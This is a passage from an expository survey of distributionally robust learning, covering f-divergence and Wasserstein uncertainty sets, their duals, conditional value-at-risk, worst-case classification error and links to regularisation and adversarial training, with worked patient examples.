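which gives half the chi-square divergence at $k=2$ and approaches Kullback-Leibler as $k\to1$. For $k>1$, the budget amounts to a ceiling of $1+k(k-1)\rho$ on the average of $r_i^k$.

The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences are infinite for any distribution that puts weight on a patient outside the sample. Total variation remains finite, so the definition of its ball has to include the restriction to reweightings. Otherwise the adversary could assign a share $\rho$ of the population to any patient imaginable. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, prove a parallel result for distributions over models instead of data. Under their conditions on $f$, the solution gives positive weight to exactly the models that have positive weight in the reference distribution, whatever the data.

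### A dual with two multipliers

Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the requirement that the ratios average 1, and a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the budget. For any weights the adversary may choose, the expected loss is at most

$$\lambda\rho+\eta+\frac1n\sum_i\big[r_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(r_i)\big],$$

because the added terms are zero or positive when the constraints hold. Each weight now appears in a term of its own, so one can maximise over each of them separately. With $f^*(s)=\max_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$, known as the conjugate of $f$, the result is

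$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The minimum equals the worst-case risk whenever $\rho>0$, because the unchanged weights then satisfy the budget strictly. There are two multipliers regardless of sample size. Duchi and Namkoong point out that if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters, the whole expression is jointly convex in the parameters and the multipliers. It doesn't require the search over every possible input that makes the dual of a moment set computationally demanding.

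The derivation also shows that examples with higher loss get at least as much weight as examples with lower loss, because the value of $t$ that maximises $st-f(t)$ never falls as $s$ rises. For a smooth $f$, a positive weight satisfies $f'(r_i)=(\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda$. An example's input and label affect its weight only through its loss, but the multipliers $\eta$ and $\lambda$ depend on all the losses. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) therefore treats the robust risk as a function of the whole sample, with weights that the adversary chooses after seeing every loss, rather than as an average of separate terms.

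### Log-sum-exp

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $f^*(s)=e^s-1$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta=\lambda\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$, and the worst-case risk becomes

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The second term, called log-sum-exp, is a smooth compromise between the average loss and the largest one, close to the average when $\lambda$ is large and to the maximum when $\lambda$ is small. The weight of an example is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, so at $\lambda=1$ a patient whose loss is 0.7 higher than another's counts about twice as much. No weight is zero as long as $\lambda$ is positive. A larger radius brings a smaller $\lambda$ and larger differences in weight.

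### Mean plus standard deviation

For the chi-square divergence, the condition on the weights reads $r_i=1+(\ell_i-\eta)/(2\lambda)$ as long as this is not negative. The ratios must average 1, so $\eta$ is the mean loss $\bar\ell$. The budget then fixes $\lambda$, and with $V$ for the variance of the losses over the sample,

$$r_i=1+\sqrt{\rho/V}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell),\qquad \text{worst-case risk}=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V}.$$

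Suppose the losses on four patients are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.275. At $\rho=0.1$, the ratios are about 0.76, 0.82, 0.88 and 1.54, and the worst-case risk is 0.67. Patients with losses above the mean get more weight, and the rest get less. The first patient's weight reaches zero at $\rho\approx1.7$. For larger $\rho$, the formula requires a negative weight, so it overstates the worst case. At $\rho=4$ it gives 1.55, which is higher than the largest loss, 1.4.

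An expression that is correct at every radius uses a single threshold $\eta$:

$$\min_\eta\ \Big\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\ \Big(\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\ell_i-\eta)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}.$$

Examples with a loss below the best threshold get zero weight. When every weight is positive, the threshold is below the smallest loss and the expression reduces to the mean plus $\sqrt{\rho V}$.

The square-root formula connects robustness to the older idea of penalising variance. If a classifier's losses vary a lot from one patient to the next, the sample average is a less reliable guide to its true risk, so it makes sense to add a variance penalty to the average. Maurer and Pontil proposed minimising such a sum directly, but the standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex in the parameters. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give the example of the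 loss $|\theta-X|$ with $X$ equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, for which the standard deviation has several local minima. The worst-case risk is convex whenever the loss is, because it is the maximum of many convex functions.

The two objectives are close but not identical. For losses within a range of width $M$, Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust penalty lies between $\sqrt{\rho V}-M\rho$ and $\sqrt{\rho V}$. When the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as in their analysis, the two penalties coincide with high probability once the sample is large relative to $M^2$ divided by the true variance. The robust penalty behaves better where they differ. Lowering the loss on an easy patient can raise a plain variance penalty by moving that patient further from the mean, but it cannot raise the worst-case risk, which is a weighted average with non-negative weights.

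### Capped weights and conditional value-at-risk

Another way to limit the adversary is to cap every ratio at $1/\alpha$ and charge nothing for weights below the cap. This corresponds to an $f$ that is 0 between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite elsewhere. Its conjugate is $\max(0,s)/\alpha$, the term $\lambda\rho$ can shrink to nothing, and the dual becomes

$$\min_\eta\ \Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(0,\ell_i-\eta)\Big\}.$$

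The adversary's best strategy is to raise the weights of the examples with the highest losses to the cap until it has used up all the weight, so the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the sample. In finance, this quantity is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For the four patients with $\alpha=1/2$, it is the average of 0.3 and 1.4, or 0.85.

Duchi and Namkoong note that a distribution satisfies the cap exactly when it describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole. CVaR is the expected loss of the worst such subpopulation, and no one has to know beforehand which patients belong to it. Because $\alpha$ is a minimum group size, it is easier to choose than a chi-square radius. A hospital may well know that it wants to protect any group larger than 5% of its patients.

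| Limit on the weights | Which examples gain weight | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, radius $\rho$ | Those with a loss above the log-sum-exp term, at an exponential rate | Minimum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda\rho$ plus log-sum-exp |
| Chi-square, radius $\rho$ | Those with a loss above the mean, in proportion to the excess | $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V}$ while no weight reaches zero |
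| Total variation, radius $\rho<1$ | Only those with the highest loss | $1-\rho$ times the average over the worst fraction $1-\rho$, plus $\rho$ times the highest loss |
| Cap of $1/\alpha$ | The worst fraction $\alpha$ | Average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ |

All of these are examples of what financial mathematicians call a coherent risk measure. Such a measure never falls when losses rise, goes up by $c$ when every loss goes up by $c$, scales with the losses, and is convex. According to *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning* (Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet, 2019), the coherent risk measures on a finite sample are exactly the worst-case averages over closed convex sets of weights. Kuhn and colleagues trace this correspondence to Artzner and co-authors (1999). Someone who chooses such a set of weights is therefore also choosing an attitude to risk, even if the aim was to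 guard against a change in population.

### What happens under the 0-1 loss

Suppose a deterministic classifier misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the training examples, so that every loss is 0 or 1. The adversary can give all misclassified examples the same weight, because replacing their weights with the average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, since $f$ is convex, does not increase the divergence. The same holds for the correctly classified examples. This leaves two unknowns, the ratio $r_1$ for errors and the ratio $r_0$ for correct predictions, which satisfy $e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1$.

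Write $E=e\,r_1$ for the error rate after reweighting. Then $r_1-1=(E-e)/e$ and $r_0-1=-(E-e)/(1-e)$, and the chi-square budget becomes

$$e(r_1-1)^2+(1-e)(r_0-1)^2=\frac{(E-e)^2}{e(1-e)}\le\rho.$$

The worst-case error is therefore

$$E=e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

as long as $r_0$ is not negative, which requires $e\le1/(1+\rho)$. For larger $e$, the adversary can remove every correct prediction and the worst-case error is 1.

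The formula depends on the classifier only through $e$. At $\rho=0.5$, two classifiers that each misclassify 10% of patients both have a worst-case error of 0.31, even if one makes its errors evenly across all ages and the other makes all of them on patients over 70. A classifier that makes no training errors has a worst-case error of 0 at any radius, since the adversary has no errors to emphasise.

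$E$ also rises with $e$ until it reaches 1, and stays at 1 for any larger $e$. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by training error, except that classifiers with a worst-case error of 1 are tied. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove this for every f-divergence with a positive radius in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. The theorem holds for a ball around the sample or around the true distribution, and for any family of classifiers. Someone who tunes a regularisation parameter by worst-case 0-1 error will therefore pick the same value as someone who tunes it by ordinary 0-1 error, provided that the worst case is below 1.

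ERM is thus a natural learner for this kind of robustness. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) studies how many examples learners, including ERM, need to come close to the smallest worst-case classification error. The task is still harder than ordinary learning. For small $e$, the chi-square formula is close to $\sqrt{\rho e}$. With $\rho=1$, a worst-case error of 10% requires an ordinary error of about 0.8%.

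The argument requires every loss to be 0 or 1, so it does not cover randomised rules, whose loss $1-h(y|x)$ can take any value in between. Suppose that 70% of patients are healthy, 30% are ill and all have the same test results. With $\rho=1$, calling everyone healthy has a worst-case error of $0.3+\sqrt{0.21}\approx0.76$. Classifying each patient by a fair coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5 on every patient, so its error is 0.5 under any reweighting. The minimax risk classifier also randomises to reduce its worst-case error.

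### Surrogate losses and the Bayes rule

In practice, a learner trains with a surrogate loss such as the logistic loss, whose values vary across misclassified examples. Hu and colleagues therefore prove two more theorems.

One result applies when the learner knows the true distribution and may use any measurable function as a classifier. The function $f$ must be differentiable. The loss must be classification-calibrated (in effect, Fisher consistent), so that minimising it leads to the Bayes rule. It must also depend only on the product of label and score when there are two classes, or treat all classes alike when there are more. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses meet these conditions. Under these assumptions, every solution of the robust problem predicts the same label as the Bayes rule for the original distribution, except possibly on inputs to which the worst-case distribution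 gives zero probability. At least one solution agrees with the Bayes rule on those inputs too.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some input the robust classifier predicts "ill" although "healthy" is more likely. Training against the worst-case distribution can produce this prediction only if "ill" is the more likely label there under that distribution, so the adversary must have multiplied the weight of "ill" by a larger factor than the weight of "healthy". But "healthy" has the higher loss, because the classifier predicts "ill". The adversary could therefore increase the expected loss by shifting some weight back to "healthy" without exceeding the budget, so the adversary's weights were not the worst case.

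The other theorem concerns a finite sample and any family of classifiers with a single real-valued score that is differentiable, at least in the generalised sense, with respect to the parameters. The loss must be differentiable in the score. Let $\theta^*$ be a stationary point of the robust problem, where the gradient vanishes. Then $\theta^*$ is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is that of the original loss times a non-negative factor that increases with the loss. This holds because the gradient of the worst-case risk is the weighted sum of the gradients on the examples, and the weights are an increasing function of the losses. Hu and colleagues use this function as the factor. For a convex loss and a linear model, $\theta^*$ is the global optimum of both problems.

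With a Kullback-Leibler ball, robust logistic regression can reduce to ordinary training with the exponential loss used in boosting. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for an example whose score times its label is $m$. When the radius makes the best $\lambda$ equal to 1, the robust learner minimises the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell_i}=1+e^{-m_i}$. This is the same as minimising the average of $e^{-m_i}$, which is the exponential loss.

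The steeper loss is classification-calibrated if the original loss is convex and classification-calibrated and the adversary's weight function is positive at a score of zero. Kullback-Leibler weights always meet the last condition. Hu and colleagues conclude that the goal of robust training in classification is still the best classifier for the training distribution, while the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers. They call this outcome too pessimistic for a method meant to handle other distributions.

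### What reweighting can still change

The theorem about unrestricted functions leaves open what happens with a linear classifier. An unrestricted function can treat every input separately, so the weights on the inputs do not change its best predictions. A linear classifier has a single straight boundary, so reducing errors in one group of patients can increase them in another, and the weights determine that trade-off. The equivalence with a steeper loss does not imply that training is unchanged either, since a linear classifier trained with the exponential loss usually differs from one trained with the logistic loss. A user also cannot choose the steeper loss in advance, because it is constructed from the weights at the robust solution, which depend on the sample, the radius and the model.

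Duchi and Namkoong tested this on images of digits. They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on neural-network features of handwritten digits, a small share of which they had replaced with typewritten ones. The training data did not mark which digits were typewritten. With 1.67% typewritten digits, a chi-square ball reduced the error on typewritten test digits from 5.07% to 3.82%, and on typewritten nines from 9.35% to 4.13%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When the training set contained no typewritten digits, the adversary had no typewritten examples whose weight it could raise. The overall error on typewritten digits then fell only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and the error on typewritten sixes rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.

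These results are consistent with the theorem about 0-1 loss. If a robustly trained classifier has a higher training error than ERM, its worst-case 0-1 error over the same ball is at least as high as ERM's. It can still make fewer errors on typewritten digits, because they are one subpopulation rather than the set of all misclassified images. Someone who cares about real groups wants low error on those groups rather than low worst-case 0-1 error, and a surrogate loss may serve them better.

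*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses this to bound the expected loss of groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, its distribution is a reweighting of the whole with ratios $r$ of at most $1/\alpha$. The average of $r^2$ is then at most $1/\alpha$, so the group lies within a chi-square radius of $1/\alpha-1$, and its expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case risk at that radius. The paper uses a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, this also covers every group, but it is larger than necessary. For a smallest group of 10%, it is 81, when 9 would be enough.

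"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" focuses on systems that drive users away. In one simulation, a classifier was retrained repeatedly on two groups of users, who left at a rate equal to the classifier's error rate on their group. Under ERM, the group that happened to shrink got worse predictions, shrank further and, in most runs, lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. With a chi-square ball, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%. In another experiment, crowd workers typed tweets with an autocomplete system, and their survey answers were used to simulate how many users would stay. Robust training raised the median satisfaction of users typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and their retention from 0.7 to 0.85.

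In reply to Hu and colleagues, Hashimoto and colleagues accept that the bound can be loose for the 0-1 loss, because the worst-case distribution may consist entirely of misclassified examples, but point out that it still bounds the risk of every group. How loose it is depends on the ball. If 5% of all patients are misclassified, a group that makes up 10% of them can have an error of at most 50%. Capping the ratios at 10 gives exactly this figure, while a chi-square ball of radius 9 gives 70%. The bound is also loose when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses, since the worst-case distribution may put its weight on them instead of on a disadvantaged group. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from the ones that have suffered discrimination.

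### Tying the weights together

The theorems of Hu and colleagues all rely on the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Their own remedy is to divide the data into groups, such as disease subtypes or the hospitals that supplied the records, and to make the adversary use one weight per group. With $p_z$ for the share of group $z$, $R_z$ for its risk and $R$ for the overall risk, the chi-square formula becomes

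$$R+\sqrt{\rho\,\textstyle\sum_z p_z(R_z-R)^2}$$

while the weights stay non-negative. The variance is now between groups, and the result no longer depends on the overall error alone. Take two groups of equal size and $\rho=0.5$. A classifier with 10% error in both has a worst-case error of 0.10, whereas one with no errors in one group and 20% in the other has a worst-case error of 0.17. The price is that someone has to specify the groups, and the guarantee covers only changes in their shares.

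*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) applies the same idea to image classifiers that must withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. These classifiers are often much less reliable on some classes than on others. The method puts a chi-square ball around the class proportions, so the adversary raises the weight of every image in a high-risk class together. A closed-form solution for the weights lets the learner adjust them and the model at the same time.

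Other recent work keeps separate weights but applies them to problems that don't involve the 0-1 loss. Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can bring real robustness when the training loss is also the loss used to judge the model, as in regression. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to train a reward model, which learns to score a language model's answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The loss is logistic, and the robust problem is convex when the score is linear in the parameters. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the two-multiplier dual and the log-sum-exp identity for a similar purpose.

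## Wasserstein balls and moved data

Unlike an f-divergence ball around the sample, a Wasserstein ball contains populations of patients who are not in the sample but resemble those who are. The designer defines resemblance by choosing how much each kind of change adds to the distance between two patients.

### The cost of a move

A transport plan assigns to each training example $z_i$ a distribution $\pi_i$ over destinations. Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, describe it as a randomised policy for carrying material from one place to another. The plan's cost is $\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_i}[c(z,z_i)]$, where $c(z,z_i)$ is the cost per unit of probability moved from $z_i$ to $z$. The optimal transport cost between $\hat p_n$ and $p$ is the lowest cost of any plan that turns $\hat p_n$ into $p$.

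The usual choice is a power of a distance $d$. The Wasserstein distance of order $q\ge1$ is

$$W_q(p,\hat p_n)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_i}\big[d(z,z_i)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where the minimum runs over all plans that end in $p$. (Most papers write $p$ for the order.) The root puts the radius $r$ in the same units as $d$. A plan that moves every patient by 0.1 has size 0.1 at every order, whereas a plan that moves 1% of patients by 10 has size 0.1 at order 1 and size 1 at order 2. Higher orders therefore discourage long moves, and the ball of a given radius shrinks as the order rises.

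For classification, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use the distance

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1[y\ne y'].$$

The first term is the distance between the inputs under some norm, and $\kappa$ is the amount that flipping the label adds. If $\kappa=2$, relabelling a patient adds as much distance as moving the patient's test results by 2. The order is 1 unless stated otherwise.

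### A price for distance

The dual follows from the same device as before. Take any plan within the budget and any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$. The unspent budget is not negative, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount cannot lower the expected loss:

$$\mathbb E_p[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi_i}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\big].$$

Each example's term is at most its value at the best single destination. Choosing the multiplier that gives the lowest bound yields

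$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\ \sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\big\}\Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. The adversary moves each example to the point that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance moved. If $\lambda$ is large enough, no example moves. For order $q$, the same formula holds with $d^q in place of $d$ and $r^q$ in place of $r$.

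Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof that the bound equals the worst-case risk for any positive radius. The proof treats the worst-case risk as a function of the transport budget. If the adversary applies one plan to half of each patient's weight and a second plan to the other half, the transport cost and expected loss are each the average of their values under the two plans. The function is therefore concave, so its graph is the lower edge of all the straight lines lying above it. The lowest such line with slope $\lambda$ is the expression in braces. The proof needs almost no conditions on the loss, but the result can fail at radius zero. Suppose all training inputs are 0 and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The risk is 0 with no budget, but any positive budget lets the adversary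 move every input slightly and raise the risk to 1.

But the worst-case risk is infinite if the loss grows too fast with distance. With a squared loss and order 1, the adversary can move a share $\epsilon$ of the population a distance $r/\epsilon$. This stays within the budget and adds about $\epsilon(r/\epsilon)^2=r^2/\epsilon$ to the risk, which grows without bound as $\epsilon$ shrinks. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) therefore recommends an order $q$ high enough that $d^q$ grows at least as fast as the loss. Order 1 is enough for the hinge and logistic losses of a linear classifier, because they grow at most linearly with distance.

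The worst-case distribution is usually simple. The adversary solves a linear problem with $n+1$ constraints. One constraint per example requires all of that example's weight to be assigned, and one more enforces the budget. If the maximum is attained, some solution uses at most $n+1$ destinations. Each example needs at least one, so at most one example splits its weight between two places, and all the others stay put or move whole.

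### Why robust training can equal regularisation

Consider a linear classifier with score $\theta^\top x$ and labels $-1$ and $+1$. The loss is $L(m)$, where the margin $m=y\,\theta^\top x$ is the label times the score. Let $L$ be convex with Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(L)$, its steepest slope, which is 1 for both the hinge and the logistic loss. Suppose also that any real vector is a possible input and that $\kappa$ is infinite, so labels cannot change.

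The dual norm

$$\|\theta\|_*=\max\{\theta^\top\Delta:\ \|\Delta\|\le1\}$$

is the most that the score can change when the input moves by one unit. Moving an example by one unit therefore raises its loss by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(L)\,\|\theta\|_*$. If $\lambda$ is at least this large, no trip pays for itself and the supremum in the dual is just the loss at the original example. If $\lambda$ is smaller, a long enough trip in the steepest direction earns more than it costs, and the gain grows without limit. The best price is therefore exactly $\mathrm{Lip}(L)\,\|\theta\|_*$, which gives

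$$\text{worst-case risk}=\frac1n\sum_iL(y_i\theta^\top x_i)+r\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

Anyone who fits a logistic regression with a penalty on the norm of the weights is thus already training against a Wasserstein ball, whose radius is the penalty weight. The norm on inputs determines the penalty:

| Distance between two inputs | Penalty on the weights | Penalty at $\theta=(3,-4)$ |
|---|---|---|
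| Euclidean length of the change | Euclidean norm | 5 |
| Largest change in any one measurement | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 7 |
| Sum of the changes in all measurements | Largest absolute weight | 4 |

In the second row, the transport cost depends only on the largest change, so the adversary can shift every other measurement by the same amount without increasing the cost. A classifier that spreads its weight over many measurements is then easy to attack, which is why the L1 penalty favours classifiers that use few of them. A designer can also assign a higher transport cost to changes in some measurements than in others. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states a duality result that allows infinite costs. If the clinic knows every patient's age exactly and expects no change in it, assigning an infinite cost to changes in age removes the age coefficient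 from the penalty.

The squared Euclidean penalty of the standard support vector machine does not come from a ball of this kind. The difference matters little in practice, because for every radius some weight on the squared penalty gives the same classifier, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out.

A small Wasserstein ball of order 1 does not guarantee that each patient's data change only slightly. With the hinge loss, if some patient has a margin below 1, the adversary can use all the movement the radius allows on that patient. With 200 patients and a radius of 0.1, that patient's test results then move by 20. The logistic loss approaches its steepest slope only at infinity, so no distribution attains the maximum. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct distributions that approach it by moving an ever smaller fraction of one example's probability mass ever further away and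 leaving the rest of the sample unchanged.

Real inputs have limits; a glucose level, for example, cannot be negative. The penalty formula is still an upper bound under such limits, but it may exceed the true worst case. For the hinge loss, a finite convex programme gives the exact value. For a neural network, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives the corresponding bound, which is the average loss plus $r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the data. This bound can be loose, because a particular network's loss may not keep rising that steeply in any direction.

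### Labels that may be wrong

With a finite $\kappa$, the adversary can also flip labels. Flipping the label of an example turns its margin from $m_i$ into $-m_i$. For the logistic loss, $L(-m_i)-L(m_i)=m_i$, so a flip pays whenever $m_i$ exceeds its price $\kappa\lambda$. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_iL(m_i)+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,m_i-\kappa\lambda)\Big\}.$$

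Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive this form in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* and interpret $\kappa$ as the designer's trust in the labels. The last term penalises very confident correct predictions, because a wrong label raises the loss most there. When $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, the adversary flips the labels of correctly classified examples that lie further than $\kappa$ from the decision boundary. If the budget is too small to flip them all, $\lambda$ rises until the adversary gains only from flips that fit within the budget. The adversary can flip at most a share $r/\kappa$ of the labels, which is 10% for $r=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.5$.

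As $\kappa$ grows, the extra term vanishes, leaving ordinary regularised logistic regression. Using ordinary regularisation therefore amounts to assuming that every recorded label is correct, which is seldom true of medical diagnoses.

An infinite $\kappa$ also fixes the share of each label. If 31% of the sample is ill, then 31% of every population in the ball is ill, and a true population with 30% ill lies outside the ball at any radius. A ball with infinite $\kappa$ will therefore usually miss $p^*$, so a guarantee that relies on the ball containing $p^*$ needs a finite $\kappa$.

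### Buying errors under the 0-1 loss

Let $d_i$ be the distance from example $i$ to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong, so $d_i = 0$ if example $i$ is already misclassified. For an example that a linear classifier gets right, $d_i = m_i/\|\theta\|_*$ if labels cannot change. If labels can change, $d_i$ is at most $\kappa$, because flipping the label makes the prediction wrong.

The adversary gains nothing from a move that stops short of an error, or from one that goes beyond the nearest error. The supremum in the dual is therefore $\max(0,1-\lambda d_i)$, and the worst-case error is

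$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\,1-\lambda d_i)\Big\}.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, solve the adversary's side of this problem as a fractional knapsack. Each error adds $1/n$ to the error rate, and turning example $i$ into an error uses $d_i/n$ of the transport budget. The adversary starts with the examples that have the smallest $d_i$, then uses any remaining budget on part of the next one.

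Suppose a classifier gets one of ten patients wrong, and the three others closest to an error are at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from one. With $r=0.1$, the adversary uses 0.02 of the budget to move the first and 0.05 to move the second. Moving the third takes 0.1, so the remaining 0.03 moves only three tenths of that patient's probability mass. The worst-case error is $0.1+0.1+0.1+0.03=0.33$. The dual gives the same value at $\lambda=1$.

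The worst-case 0-1 error over an f-divergence ball depends only on the training error, but over a Wasserstein ball it also depends on how close the correctly classified examples are to the decision boundary. Let $\eta$ be the smallest of these distances. When the radius $r$ is below $\eta/n$, the adversary can move only part of one example's probability mass across the boundary, and the worst-case error is the training error plus $r/\eta$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for small enough radii the robust classifier makes the fewest possible training errors and, among classifiers that do so, has the largest $\eta$. For separable data this is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example.

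At larger radii the adversary can cause many errors, so the worst-case error no longer depends on the nearest example alone. To get a share $\alpha$ of the population misclassified, the adversary must move the distribution by $\alpha$ times the average distance to misclassification among the closest share $\alpha$. The worst-case error is therefore at most $\alpha$ exactly when this product is at least $r$. The average distance of the closest share is the conditional value-at-risk of the distance to misclassification, with short distances as the bad outcomes. If $\alpha$ is the smallest worst-case error that any allowed classifier achieves, the classifiers that achieve it are those that maximise this average. Zhang and colleagues extend this link between worst-case error and conditional value-at-risk to every finite order, with $d_i^q$ in place of $d_i$.

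Lee and Raginsky use an example to show how a Wasserstein ball can detect a rule that fails when the data move slightly. The data lie between 0 and 1. One rule has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has zero loss below 1 and a loss of $a$ from 1 upwards. ERM always picks the second rule, and reweighting the sample cannot change that. Suppose there are 100 examples, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.99, and the ball has radius $r=0.001$. The adversary can move the top four examples to 1, so the second rule has a worst-case risk of $0.04a$. The robust learner therefore picks the first rule once $a$ exceeds 25.

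For linear classifiers, the price $\lambda$ can be absorbed into the length of the weight vector. With an intercept $b$ and no label flips, the learning problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta,b}\ r\|\theta\|_*+\frac1n\sum_iR\big(y_i(\theta^\top x_i+b)\big),$$

where the ramp loss $R(m)$ is 1 for $m\le0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $m=1$ and stays there. It matches the hinge loss for positive margins but stops rising once the prediction is wrong. A hopelessly misclassified example costs the learner no more than one that is barely on the wrong side.

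The flat part makes the problem non-convex, but standard descent methods found what appeared to be the global minimum in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's simulations when the sample was large enough. The flat part also limits the influence of mislabelled points. When they mislabelled roughly 5% to 15% of the training points in the same simulations and moved those points further from the true boundary, the test error of the hinge-loss classifier rose steeply, while that of the ramp-loss classifier changed much less. The direction of this effect makes sense because the hinge loss of a mislabelled point keeps growing with its distance from the boundary. The size of the effect may not carry over to real data, since the data were artificial and a straight boundary separated them before the corruption.

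### A fixed budget for every example

In adversarial training, the learner changes each training input, within a fixed limit, so as to raise its loss as much as possible, and then trains on the changed inputs. A Wasserstein ball leads to the same problem when its order goes to infinity. The distance of infinite order is the longest move in the plan rather than an average, so a radius of $r$ means that no example moves further than $r$. Under mild conditions, which Peyré and Zhang and colleagues state in slightly different forms, the worst-case risk is

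$$\frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{z:\,d(z,z_i)\le r}\ell(z).$$

No price $\lambda$ is needed, because the examples no longer share a budget. If $\kappa$ is larger than $r$, no label can change either.

For a linear classifier with a decreasing loss, the worst move lowers each margin by $r\|\theta\|_*$, so the worst-case risk is the average of $L(m_i-r\|\theta\|_*)$. With the hinge loss and $\|\theta\|_*=1$, a patient with a margin of 3 adds nothing to this risk at $r=0.5$. At order 1, the worst-case risk includes the full penalty $r\|\theta\|_*$ even if every patient has a margin of 3, because a small fraction of one patient's probability mass can move far enough to raise the average loss by almost that much.

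The worst-case error for the ten patients above depends strongly on the order of the Wasserstein distance. At $r=0.1$ it is 0.33 for order 1. For order 2, the mean squared distance moved can be at most 0.01. That is enough to move the patient at distance 0.2 across the boundary, along with 24% of the probability mass of the patient at distance 0.5, so the worst-case error is 0.224. For infinite order, no patient can move more than 0.1, which is too little for any correctly classified patient to cross the boundary, so the error stays at 0.1.

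Under the 0-1 loss, a fixed budget also does less to encourage wide margins. Every classifier that separates the data with a margin above $r$ has a worst-case error of zero, so the objective does not distinguish between them. Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that the margin then depends on the training algorithm, whereas a small Wasserstein ball of order 1 selects the classifier with the largest margin.

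For a neural network, the inner maximum is hard to compute, so practical methods approximate it with gradient steps. Sinha and co-authors keep the order finite and fix the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ instead of the radius. Lee and Raginsky describe this as a relaxed version of the robust problem. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to some radius, but that radius depends on the classifier, so Peyré warns that the two problems are not the same for an arbitrary fixed $\lambda$.

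### When the distance does not reflect meaning

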